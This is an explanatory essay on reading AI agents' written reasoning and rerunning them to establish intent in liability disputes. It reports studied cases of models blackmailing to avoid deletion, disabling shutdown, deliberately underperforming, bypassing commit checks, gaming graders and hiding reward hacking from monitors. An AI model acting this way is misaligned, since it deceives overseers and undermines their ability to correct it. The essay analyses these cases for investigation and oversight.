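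Some simpler systems may lack the beliefs that some definitions of intent require. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, without building a model of the world. It uses the legal theorist Antony Duff's account of intent, in which a person wants a result, believes that an action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. These agents arguably want whatever earned them rewards in training, but the paper acknowledges that calling their learned habits "beliefs" may stretch the word too far.

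Inferring beliefs from behaviour is also difficult. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests a model that observes an agent's path and infers its desires and beliefs to predict its goal. Editing the inferred desires changed the predictions substantially, but editing the inferred beliefs changed them by only about 0.02 after a quarter of the path, and by less at the halfway point. This may be a feature of that model. If it holds more widely, the difference in beliefs between cases B and C, which matters more for most civil claims, will be harder to infer from behaviour than the difference in aims between cases A and B.

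Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person. One has learned to like killing dogs, so its action fails the doctrine of double effect, while the other car's identical action satisfies it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify a system that reveals only its inputs and actions. An investigator could ask the system to state its intentions, but would have to rely on its honesty.

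## Does an agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

Most agents write some reasoning before they run a command, so if the log keeps this text, an investigator may have the agent's own account of what it did. Experiments suggest that the text is good evidence of what the agent had noticed but weaker evidence of why it acted. Agents also act on information they never mention, so harmless-looking reasoning doesn't clear them.

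### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs a calculation called a forward pass over its whole input, including what it has written so far. The calculation gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the input and starts again.

An agent's model generates both its reasoning and its commands one token at a time. By the time the agent writes `rm -rf /data/old`, its earlier sentences are part of the input, so they can change which command it writes. But the model computes a vast number of internal values to produce each token, and nothing in the process checks that the text describes those values. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers and finished tasks, which favours text that helps the model succeed, whether or not that text reports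 how it succeeded.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning text can misreport what the model computed. The model may already have settled on an answer and then write reasons for it, much as people rationalise decisions. It may need the extra forward passes that come with writing, while the words themselves have little to do with what it is computing. Or its choice and order of words may carry information that a human reader wouldn't notice. Researchers use a different test for each:

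- To detect rationalisation, they plant something that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- To find out whether the words matter, they cut or alter the text and check whether the answer changes.
- To detect hidden information, they reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and check whether the model does worse.

The main worry in the disk-space run is that the agent's stated reason may be a rationalisation. The agent had just listed the folders by size, so it could have chosen the largest one and only then written that it "looks like old temporary files".

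### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning text is faithful if it reports what caused the model's action. It is monitorable if a person or another AI model can use it to predict some property of the model's behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) takes the second definition from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who distinguish three kinds of property: the outcome (such as whether the agent cheated on the task), the process (which steps it took) and the influence (what made it act that way).

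After an incident, investigators usually know the outcome and can read most of the process from the tool calls. They need the agent's written reasoning mainly to learn what influenced its actions. Some of the most encouraging results concern outcomes. In work by Baker and colleagues, for example, AI monitors that read models' reasoning were highly reliable at catching them cheating on coding tasks. The same reasoning may not explain why a model cheated.

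Since releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has compared monitors that see only a model's actions, only its reasoning, or both, according to Davies and Bearman. An investigator already has the actions, so the gap between monitors that see only the actions and those that see both helps show how much the reasoning adds.

Two studies in Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that faithfulness and monitorability do not always occur together. In one, three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and inspect) looked for security flaws in computer code. In one of these models, DeepSeek-14B, Li and colleagues disabled an internal pattern associated with spotting a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they disabled patterns chosen at random. This is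 some evidence that the step described in the model's written reasoning played a part in its answer.

They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct. The jury agreed with human reviewers on 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses. Calling every analysis correct would have produced 53% agreement. In one case, all three jurors accepted DeepSeek-14B's incorrect claim that stray null characters had caused a memory overflow. Across the three models whose analyses it judged, the jury rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. A confident, well-written explanation of a deletion could mislead a human reader in the same way, particularly one who doesn't know the backup system.

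In the other study, a monitor had to detect whether a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. It succeeded, but a simple rule that used only the final answer also succeeded, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the model's reasoning was faithful.

### The hint experiment

Much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from an experiment that researchers have repeated in many forms:

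1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Check whether it switches to that option more often than it would choose it by chance. If so, the hint caused the extra switches.
4. Read the reasoning behind the switched answers to see whether it mentions the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that planted hints could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Those models predated today's reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the experiment on two early reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often didn't mention the hints they had used, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) puts the share they mentioned as low as 25% for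 some types of hint.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it had shown it could answer. The hint was a wrong answer placed in a block of data around the question, as if someone had left the answer key there by mistake.

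All eleven models followed the hint more often than chance would explain, and many frequently did so without mentioning it. After subtracting how often each model chose the same option without a hint, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it left them out. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but mentioned them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often but left them out the most. An investigator therefore needs figures for the specific model involved.

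Those figures also depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), overall faithfulness was 69.7% under one automated method of reading the text and 82.6% under another. For hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Opposing experts in court could produce a similar gap by choosing different criteria.

These rates don't show what happened in a single run. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 30% without it. The hint must then have influenced at least half of the hinted answers in the runs that included it, because (60 − 30) / 60 = 0.5. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in only 10% of those hinted answers, it reports the influence at most a fifth as often as it should. Guan and colleagues and Bürger and colleagues both use this calculation, but Bürger and colleagues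 warn that it can't identify which answers the hint influenced. A court usually has to explain one deletion, and a low score would make it distrust the written reasoning without showing what the reasoning left out.

### Information that arrives through a tool

In the hint experiment, the hint is usually in the user's message. Agents get much of their information from files, emails and searches, and models seem less likely to report that information from these sources influenced them.

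In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models, using 5,000 prompts that contained information about a user's preferences, such as political leaning or level of expertise. One prompt concerned a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The information appeared either in the user's message or, word for word, in the result of a tool call. When an answer matched the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

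All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the information came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to work out the preference from raw material, such as a set of emails, than when they had a plain summary.

Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the text became less informative about users' messages. They also used an AI monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, to judge from the whole transcript whether a model had tailored its answer. Access to the reasoning improved the monitor's accuracy slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the preference came through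 a tool.

In case B, the agent would also get the note about the index from a file it had opened. The comparison is inexact because Gema and colleagues studied users' preferences rather than warnings, and they wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it. Even so, their findings are a reason not to read much into the agent's failure to mention the note.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

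Emmons and colleagues argued in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper that when a problem takes more steps than a model can do in one forward pass, the model has to do some of the work in writing, where a monitor can read it. If one pass is enough, the written reasoning may be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had.

They tested this with a harder hint. The prompt gave a calculation that led to the wrong answer, rather than the answer itself. One example was (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, which makes 26, and dividing by 4 leaves 2, or option C. The Gemini models in the experiment couldn't reliably do this calculation without writing it down. They followed hard hints much less often than simple ones, and when they did follow one, they often showed the working.

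Dhoot and colleagues found much the same in most of their eleven models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hard hints, but it almost always mentioned them. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, which followed hard hints without mentioning them 17 percentage points more often than chance would explain, though it was given a different type of puzzle from the other models. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that ignored a hard hint was unable to solve it or was less willing to use a planted answer once it had to spell out how it got there.

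Models differ in how much they can do without written reasoning. Most of the eleven tested needed to write out their working to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well without it. Dhoot and colleagues also found that the models often wrote out their working even when they didn't need to. If an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention a consequence, that is therefore some evidence that the agent didn't consider it, but models may lose this habit if training discourages it.

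Bürger and colleagues think that Emmons and colleagues drew the wrong distinction, because a model may need to write to solve a task and still use a particular fact without writing about it. In their example, a model making a medical diagnosis has to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but the patient's age can then affect the diagnosis in a single forward pass.

The researchers tested the idea on hard prediction tasks with four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. They looked only at answers that the model had less than a 1% chance of giving without written reasoning, to make sure the reasoning was necessary. In a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of those correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites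 a similar result from the MonitorBench benchmark, in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the reasoning leading to it.

The absence of a plan from an agent's written reasoning is therefore stronger evidence against a long scheme than against a single intended step. An agent that spent 40 steps finding every copy of the backups and getting round the permissions that protected them would probably have to write down some of its plan. Choosing the largest folder in a list takes very little thought, so the agent in case B could write several careful lines about how much space the build needs without mentioning the index.

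### How training changes the text

A developer can make reasoning text less informative without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

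*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The amount of open discussion stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, so the grading penalty probably caused the drop. It was a small run and didn't contribute to any model Google released.

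Someone searching the text for shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. The behaviour had got worse even though the text looked better. If an agent's developer had trained it in this way, a log with no mention of the index would be weak evidence about whether the agent knew of it, and the deployer could not tell from the log that the agent had been trained like this. A deployer who wants to treat a missing mention as evidence should therefore ask the developer whether training ever penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning.

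Ordinary training may have a milder effect. Dhoot and colleagues ran the simple hint on successive public versions of one model, OLMo-3, with 100 questions and 20 attempts at each. After training on example answers, the model didn't mention 43% of the hints it followed. It often worked out the right answer, noticed that the planted one was different and wrote that it would go with the planted one anyway. After the next stage, training on preferences between pairs of answers, it didn't mention 57%. It now tended to rework its derivation until it reached the planted answer, then present the result as its own. The final stage made no significant difference. OLMo-3 is only one family of models, but the change is a reason to be wary of persuasive text, because the later version's reasoning would look more coherent to a reader who didn't know about the hint.

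Newer models may also depend less on written reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, and a much larger set of tasks that the model could do without any written reasoning. By Emmons and colleagues' argument, a lack of written reasoning about those tasks is now weaker evidence than it was for earlier models. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could better control what appeared in its reasoning when instructed to, though Davies and Bearman point out that a model with this ability doesn't necessarily use it to hide anything. Google said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than Google's past models, but that the model's reasoning was still legible.

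Some written reasoning is hard to understand. Davies and Bearman mention that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original text, presumably because readers couldn't follow it. In a lawsuit, each side might offer its own interpretation. Customers usually receive summaries of the reasoning, and Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove hedging and self-correction. A summary could reduce "This might be the index, I should check" and "this is the index" to the same sentence, although the first suggests recklessness and the second suggests knowledge.

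### Deleting sentences to see whether they mattered

Investigators who have the raw text and access to the same model can test whether a sentence in the reasoning influenced the action. They have the model continue the reasoning many times from just before the sentence, without it, and many times from just after it, then compare how often the agent takes the same action. If the agent deletes the folder in 90 of 100 continuations with the sentence "the backups take up most of the space" and in 20 of 100 without it, the sentence probably helped cause the deletion.

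If removing a sentence doesn't change the action, the result is harder to interpret. The sentence may have been idle commentary, or the model may have reached the same idea again a few lines later because something earlier in its input kept leading it there. Investigators should therefore check whether the idea comes back in the new text and, if it does, remove it there too. They also need to check where the cut was made, because a model that has already written "so I'll delete /data/old" is likely to delete it even if the sentence before is removed.

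Early experiments of this kind suggested that the reasoning as a whole often had little effect on the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted models' reasoning and found that the answers often stayed the same. More recently, Macar and colleagues tested individual sentences in a scenario where models blackmail people who are about to delete them, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate alarming actions by AI models. Sentences expressing a wish to survive, which a prosecutor would certainly quote, had a negligible effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail.

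This result makes such a sentence poor evidence that a wish to survive drove the blackmail. The sentence is still good evidence that the model had registered the threat of deletion, because it could hardly have written about the threat otherwise. In case B, a sentence about the index may have had no effect on the deletion, as one would expect, since losing the index did nothing to further the agent's aim. But that lack of effect would not show that the agent was unaware of what it had written.

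### Explanations given afterwards

The engineer who discovers the loss will probably ask the agent why it deleted the folder. The agent will answer by running new forward passes over whatever session text the harness has kept. It has no record of the calculations behind the original command, so it is in much the same position as anyone else reading the log. The wording of the question also becomes part of its input, so "Why did you ignore the index?" can prompt an apology even from an agent that had no information that the index existed.

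A model has one advantage over other readers because it tends to behave like itself. Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 leading models and argued in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models' explanations of their own answers help people predict their behaviour. An auditor deciding whether to put the agent back to work could use such an explanation. But a court needs to know what caused one past action, and a model can describe its general behaviour well while being wrong about that particular action.

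The agent's closing message to the user is less reliable than its reasoning before the command. *Lie to Me* reports that models' reasoning often showed awareness of a hint that the answer shown to the user didn't mention. If an agent's reasoning mentions backups but its closing message describes "old files", the investigator should give more weight to the reasoning. The difference may also be worth investigating, though the agent may only have been keeping its message short.

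### Why a stated plan counts for more than silence

An agent's written reasoning can omit a harm for many reasons. The agent may not have known about the harm. It may have known and taken the harm into account without mentioning it, as the models in the diagnosis task did with the patient's sex. Its training may have discouraged it from writing about the harm, or a summary of its reasoning may have left the harm out. In every case but the first, the agent may still have intended or foreseen the harm.

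A specific written plan is better evidence of intent than a vague one. Suppose the agent writes "nightly-backups is 212 GB, removing it will free enough space" and its next command removes that folder. To write this, the agent had to recognise what the folder was. The command does exactly what the sentence describes, and the agent wrote the sentence first, so it can't have been a response to a complaint. A vague sentence such as "cleaning up old data" doesn't show that the agent recognised the folder or planned to remove it, and could precede the deletion in any of the three cases.

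The same reasoning applies to statements that favour the agent. "This folder contains only temporary files" could be an honest belief or a rationalisation. The statement is more convincing if the agent had just looked inside the folder and seen temporary files, and much less convincing if it had just read in a note that the folder also held the index.

Even a specific plan is a starting point for further tests. *Model Incrimination* uses reasoning text to form hypotheses about why a model acted, then tests them by changing the environment, which can give firmer answers than the text alone. In one case, a model called Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to make a small change to a software library, but many old errors would block the change until someone fixed them.

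In 13% of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions by bypassing the check, and its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". These remarks suggested that the model was avoiding effort, and later tests supported that interpretation. The tests produced no substantial evidence that the model knew its user would disapprove, although its reasoning also included claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

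### Fiction, role-play and suspected tests

A plan can be specific, come before the act and match it exactly, and still mislead, because the agent may not have taken the situation to be real. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have less alarming explanations. Several of them depend on what the model thought was going on:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its surroundings as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along.
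- Other Gemini models recognised that a scenario was testing for a particular kind of misbehaviour, and then misbehaved on purpose.
- DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test. The documents it had read described what would happen if it scored too well, and it often took them as an instruction to underperform.
- Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers fed it false and damaging stories about Anthropic. It had interpreted the stories as an attempt to hijack it.

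In each of these cases, a quotation from the reasoning could sound like a confession if a lawyer left out what the model believed about its setting. Investigators should read the text from the start of the session and look for signs that the agent believed it was in a story, a game or a test. They should also read the instructions, because if a user asked for a thriller about a saboteur, a paragraph about destroying backups is the work the user requested. If the agent runs a command on a real disk, the request for fiction is no longer enough to explain the act, though the agent may still have believed that the disk was part of the game.

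An agent's belief that it is in a test affects whether it knew it would cause harm, much as a mistake about the folder's contents would. Suppose the agent in case A writes "this is obviously a test environment, so these backups aren't real" before it deletes them. It meant to remove the files but did not expect anyone to lose data, so the loss looks more like an accident. If it wrote "this may be a test" instead, it had noticed that the backups might be real, and a person who went ahead knowing that could be reckless.

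An agent's stated suspicion that it is being tested may itself be a rationalisation, and a deployer would have an interest in quoting it. The suspicion is more credible if something in the input prompted it, such as a folder called `sandbox` or a company with an implausible name. Explicit suspicion was fairly uncommon in Gema and colleagues' experiment. For 11 of the 15 models, it appeared in fewer than 5% of transcripts in every condition, but it reached 14.1% for Kimi K2.6 in one condition. These figures cover only written suspicions, and a model might leave a suspicion out of its reasoning just as it leaves out a hint.

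### Reading the text in cases A, B and C

In case A, the written reasoning can nearly settle what the agent was doing. If it identifies the folder as backups, gives their size as the reason for choosing them and leads straight to the command, it is evidence that the agent knew the folder held backups and used their loss as a means. An investigator could strengthen the evidence about means by removing the sentence and letting the model continue. If the text mentions only "the largest folder", it fits cases A and C equally well, and the files the agent had opened are better evidence.

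Whether an agent fits case B depends on whether it mentioned the index before the deletion and what it wrote next. "The backups need this index, but the build comes first" is strong evidence that the agent expected the loss. "The backup tool will rebuild the index automatically" shows that the agent knew about the file but wrongly believed that deleting it was harmless, which puts it in case C. A lawyer who quoted only the mention of the index would make these two agents look the same.

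The written reasoning helps least in case C, where the deployer wants to prove that the agent did not know something. An agent making an honest mistake would mention only temporary files, but the agent in case B could write the same lines, especially if it had learned about the index from a file. The deployer has a better argument if nothing in the agent's input at the time showed that the index existed or that the backups needed it. The agent could then have known only from its training, for example because it recognised the backup software and knew how it stores an index. Apart from that possibility, the argument rests on the agent's input and would hold even without any reasoning text in the log.

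## Can rerunning the agent tell a deliberate act from a mistake?

An investigator who doubts an agent's written reasoning can put the agent back in the same situation, change one feature and see whether it still acts the same way. With enough repeats, this shows whether the act depended on that feature. Reruns are less reliable for showing what the agent had noticed in the run that caused the harm, which is usually what the parties dispute.

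Researchers call this kind of inquiry model forensics, and they usually take their hypotheses from the agent's reasoning text. For example, Ward and colleagues' behavioural test reruns the agent in a scenario where the harm is certain.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a bad action as misalignment if the system knew the action went against the user's intent and took it anyway, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. The right fix depends on which it was. A filter that blocks destructive commands until someone approves them would stop a confused agent, but an agent that was deliberately subverting its user would find a way around it.

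These definitions only partly match the three disk-space cases. Case C is a mistake. In cases A and B the agent knew the backups would be lost, but it may have thought the company wouldn't mind, perhaps because the backups were years old. If so, it caused the loss knowingly but without defying anyone, and neither definition quite fits. A forensic finding of "no misalignment" therefore doesn't settle a tort claim, which depends on what the actor knew would happen.

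### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

The case of Kimi K2 Thinking shows how much rerunning an agent can establish. The user asked the model to write a hook, a script that runs a type checker over the library and blocks any commit (a saved change) that fails. The model then had to add a small marker file and commit it. The library already contained errors, so the hook blocked the model's own commit. In 13% of runs, the model got the commit past the hook without fixing them all.

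If the model was avoiding effort, as its remarks suggested, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The investigators reduced the number of errors, and the shortcut rate fell smoothly.

Kimi might instead have misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone. To check, the investigators described the situation to Kimi in the third person and asked what should be done. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors, but it never did. Together, the two results are good evidence that the workaround was deliberate.

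It was harder to establish whether Kimi knew that its user would object. The investigators let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would expose the workaround, so a model trying to hide it should choose a narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly, but Kimi did not.

The investigators therefore did not conclude that the model was misaligned, but they did not clear it either, because the last test could have failed for other reasons. Kimi may have suspected a test, found the choice of reviews confusing, or been willing to cut a corner but not to cover it up. *Model Incrimination* calls this an "absence-of-evidence" case. Choosing a narrow review would have been strong evidence of guilty knowledge, but choosing a broad one proves little, since people often don't bother to hide actions they know others would dislike.

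A later study, *Why do models task game*, found clearer signs in another model, DeepSeek v4 Pro. In a similar task with 258 old errors, the model left them unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, usually by writing a hook that checked only the files in the current commit. The researchers then added a warning that a grader would check whether the hook covered every file. The warning reduced the shortcuts, but it also restated the requirement, so the drop alone could mean the model understood the task better.

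The comparison between graders avoids this problem because the wording was otherwise nearly the same. Shortcuts decreased less when the grader was a simple text-matching script than when it was a senior engineer. The model often guessed in its reasoning that the script would look only for a particular command, and wrote a hook that contained the command but didn't always run it. An agent that adjusts its shortcut to what a checker can detect understands to some degree that the checker would reject the shortcut.

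### Restarting from a logged step

The same study investigated a single run by restarting it partway through, which is closer to what an investigator would do after an incident. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard chart draw in under 150 milliseconds. It was to mark its change as ready if it succeeded, or leave the change as a draft and undo its work if it failed. The automatic test for the chart's speed and appearance was switched off. In this run, the model met the time limit by altering what the chart displayed, noted that the automatic checks wouldn't catch this, and marked the change as ready.

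The researchers restarted the run from step 111 of 133, just before the model committed to the cheat. In one set of reruns they added a notice that the test was back on, and the cheating disappeared. In another they added a notice that the test was still off, which had at most a minor effect. This second notice served as a placebo. It also interrupted the agent and mentioned the test, so the researchers could use it to measure how much of the change came from the reminder alone.

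This is strong evidence that the cheat depended on the missing check. It is weaker evidence that the model knew it was doing wrong, because the model could also infer from being told about a required test that the chart's appearance matters. Earlier log entries show what the model had understood. At step 17 it had written that it should keep the output the same, and it had twice undone changes that broke this rule.

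### Asking the model about somebody else

Third-person questions can also reveal a gap between the standard a model can describe and the one it follows. Aditya and Gerson, who ran a series of forensic case studies, gave Kimi K2 Thinking 15 attempts to guess a secret number between 1 and 1,024. The "higher" or "lower" replies were wrong 30% of the time, and the game's source code showed which file held the number. Kimi opened that file, or otherwise cheated, in 76.8% of runs.

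Kimi said yes about 80% of the time when asked afterwards whether reading the file had been a legitimate solution, but never said yes when asked about the same behaviour in the third person. Aditya and Gerson interpret the difference as a degree of rationalisation.

The third-person answer shows that the model could recognise the behaviour as cheating, but not that this judgement played any part in the original run. The first-person answer has the same weakness as any explanation given afterwards. For liability, such evidence better supports a claim that the agent should have known than a claim that it knew. In the disk-space run, an investigator could describe the folder to a fresh copy of the agent and ask whether a careful administrator would delete it. A firm "no" would make the deletion look careless, but it wouldn't distinguish between the three cases.

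### Alarming acts with ordinary causes

Forensic work has often made frightening behaviour look less frightening. In the best-known example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a fictional scenario when it faced deletion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises work by Hopman and colleagues, who removed one instruction that told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests.

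The calculation used earlier for hints gives (86 − 18) / 86 = 0.79, so at least 79% of the blackmail that occurred with the instruction would not have occurred without it. That moves some responsibility to whoever wrote the prompt. But the blackmail still wasn't an accident or a side effect, because the model used the threat to try to avoid deletion.

Other cases look like confusion. DeepSeek R1, the model that mistook documents about a mathematics test for an instruction to do badly, underperformed on purpose in 60.5% of runs. When Aditya and Gerson made clear that the user wasn't asking for this, the rate fell to 4.2%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero, but Aditya and Gerson are less sure why because they couldn't read its full reasoning. In another experiment, models disabled a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of problems. They stopped doing this when the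 instructions said that allowing shutdown took priority.

A small prompt to reflect is sometimes enough to stop an agent's misbehaviour. Kimi K2 Thinking, asked to improve another model's mathematics, often copied the answers to the practice questions into its solution. It stopped when the harness made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement. The result would also interest a claimant, because it shows a simple precaution the deployer could have taken.

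"Benign" in this literature means that the model wasn't pursuing hostile goals of its own, which is a lower bar than legal innocence. For example, Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos Preview traced overly aggressive actions to an overzealous drive to complete the user's task, which outweighed concern about the risks. A person who knowingly took a serious risk to finish a task could well be reckless.

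### What makes harmful choices more likely

Single cases can't show how common each explanation is, and the researchers chose them because something alarming had happened. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 scenarios for *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In each scenario, a model could do something its operators would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 features of the circumstances independently of each other, across 23 models and more than 600,000 runs.

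Six features were strategic, meaning they changed what a goal-driven agent would gain from misbehaving. They included a conflict between the AI's goals and the humans', a threat to replace the AI, human review of its actions, and whether the misbehaviour would work. The other six, such as the date or an instruction to consult humans, didn't change those incentives.

Each group explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour. Among the strategic features, an explicit goal and a goal conflict had the largest effects, and each raised the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of about 1.5. Among the other features, instructions about avoiding misaligned actions and about acting independently mattered most. The split depends on which features the researchers chose. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* states that there is less evidence about why the features matter. For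 example, a goal conflict might give the model a reason to delete a message, or it might just draw the model's attention to the chance of deleting it.

An expert witness who adjusts a scenario until the agent misbehaves can misidentify the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues had to make such adjustments because misbehaviour was so rare in their first versions. Suppose an expert can't reproduce a deletion, keeps editing the scenario until the agent deletes the folder, and then removes the suspected cause. Deletions will probably become rarer whichever feature the expert removes, because the expert tuned the rest of the scenario with that feature present. The researchers reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and models.

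Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied choices like the one in case A, where the model can keep its assigned goal only by doing harm. They had the model compare goals by importance and harms by severity, then used the resulting rankings to predict its choices. The model was more likely to do harm when the goal was more important, and less likely when the harm was more severe. The sum of these two effects explained over half of the variation in conflicts they had held back from the analysis. They tested only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the result may not hold for the much stronger agents now in use.

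Their breakdown of the harm rate is useful for any rerun:

harm rate = share of runs that reach a choice × share of those choices that are harmful

Suppose an agent deletes the backups in 5 of 100 reruns, refuses to in 5, and never reaches the backup folder in the other 90. The harm rate is only 5%, but the agent chose harm in half of the runs where it faced the choice. In one study's simulated office tasks, low harm rates came mostly from runs in which the agent never reached the decision.

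The model also chose harm more often when it had to respond with a tool call than when it answered in free text, and less often when it had to discover the facts itself. Asking an agent in a chat window whether it would delete the folder is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning it with access to the disk and shell.

### Evidence from inside the model

Anyone with a copy of the model can also measure the probability it gives to words it hasn't written. In the guessing game, Aditya and Gerson stopped Kimi K2 Thinking after each paragraph of its reasoning and measured how likely it was to continue with "But maybe we can cheat". The runs split into two groups within the first few paragraphs. About 80% of the runs where the probability stayed high ended in cheating, while few of those where it dropped did. When Kimi wrote openly about cheating, it typically did so about 88% of the way through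 its first block of reasoning, so the tendency was visible in the probabilities much earlier than in the text.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes each token. In 2026, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a tool that translates activations into sentences, and it detected a model's unwritten suspicions that it was being tested. In case B, a similar tool might show that the agent represented the index as important to the backups, even though its reasoning text mentioned only temporary files.

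Such a finding would be evidence of awareness, but an active representation of "backup index" doesn't show that the agent expected to lose the backups. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also cautions that one part of a model might drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it, so attributing a single state of mind to the whole model may be misleading. To learn whether the representation influenced the deletion, researchers would have to suppress it and rerun the agent, as Li and colleagues did with the pattern for spotting security flaws. If the model is closed, only its developer, who may be a defendant, can do this.

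### Is it still the same situation?

A rerun is informative only if the agent faces much the same situation as before and believes it is real. Models can often tell when they are being tested. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3, a newer model, referred to the evaluation setup in about 61% of its runs on a set of benchmark tasks. An agent that deleted the backups in real use might leave them alone in a rerun if it suspects a test.

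Lim and Neo (2026) address this concern in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut real coding sessions partway through and had another AI model play the user and write the tool results from that point on. An AI judge compared these transcripts with other real sessions and picked them as the more realistic 42% of the time. The figure was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios built from scratch. In 900 continuations, no model stated outright that it was being tested, though models voiced some uncertainty in five. Two of those five were among Kimi K3's 300 runs, so its suspicions seem to depend heavily on the setting. An investigator with a real incident log can start from the same kind of realistic opening, though a model may still have suspicions that it doesn't write down.

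The same technique helps with outside services. An investigator can't send the original emails again or repeat a payment, and a live website may have changed. A language model can write plausible replies instead, but some details may look fake. In Lim and Neo's audits, Kimi K3 wrote that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". The disk-space run avoids most of these problems because everything that mattered was on one disk.

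Developers also retire models, and a successor may behave differently. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at the guessing game in 76.8% of runs, while the later Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6%. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) checked for such differences by repeating an experiment from Gemini 2.5 Flash on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the same tasks and changes. Nobody can make that comparison once the old model is gone. If a model's weights were downloadable and someone kept a copy, an investigator can still run it after it is retired, but a closed model has to be rerun before the developer withdraws it.

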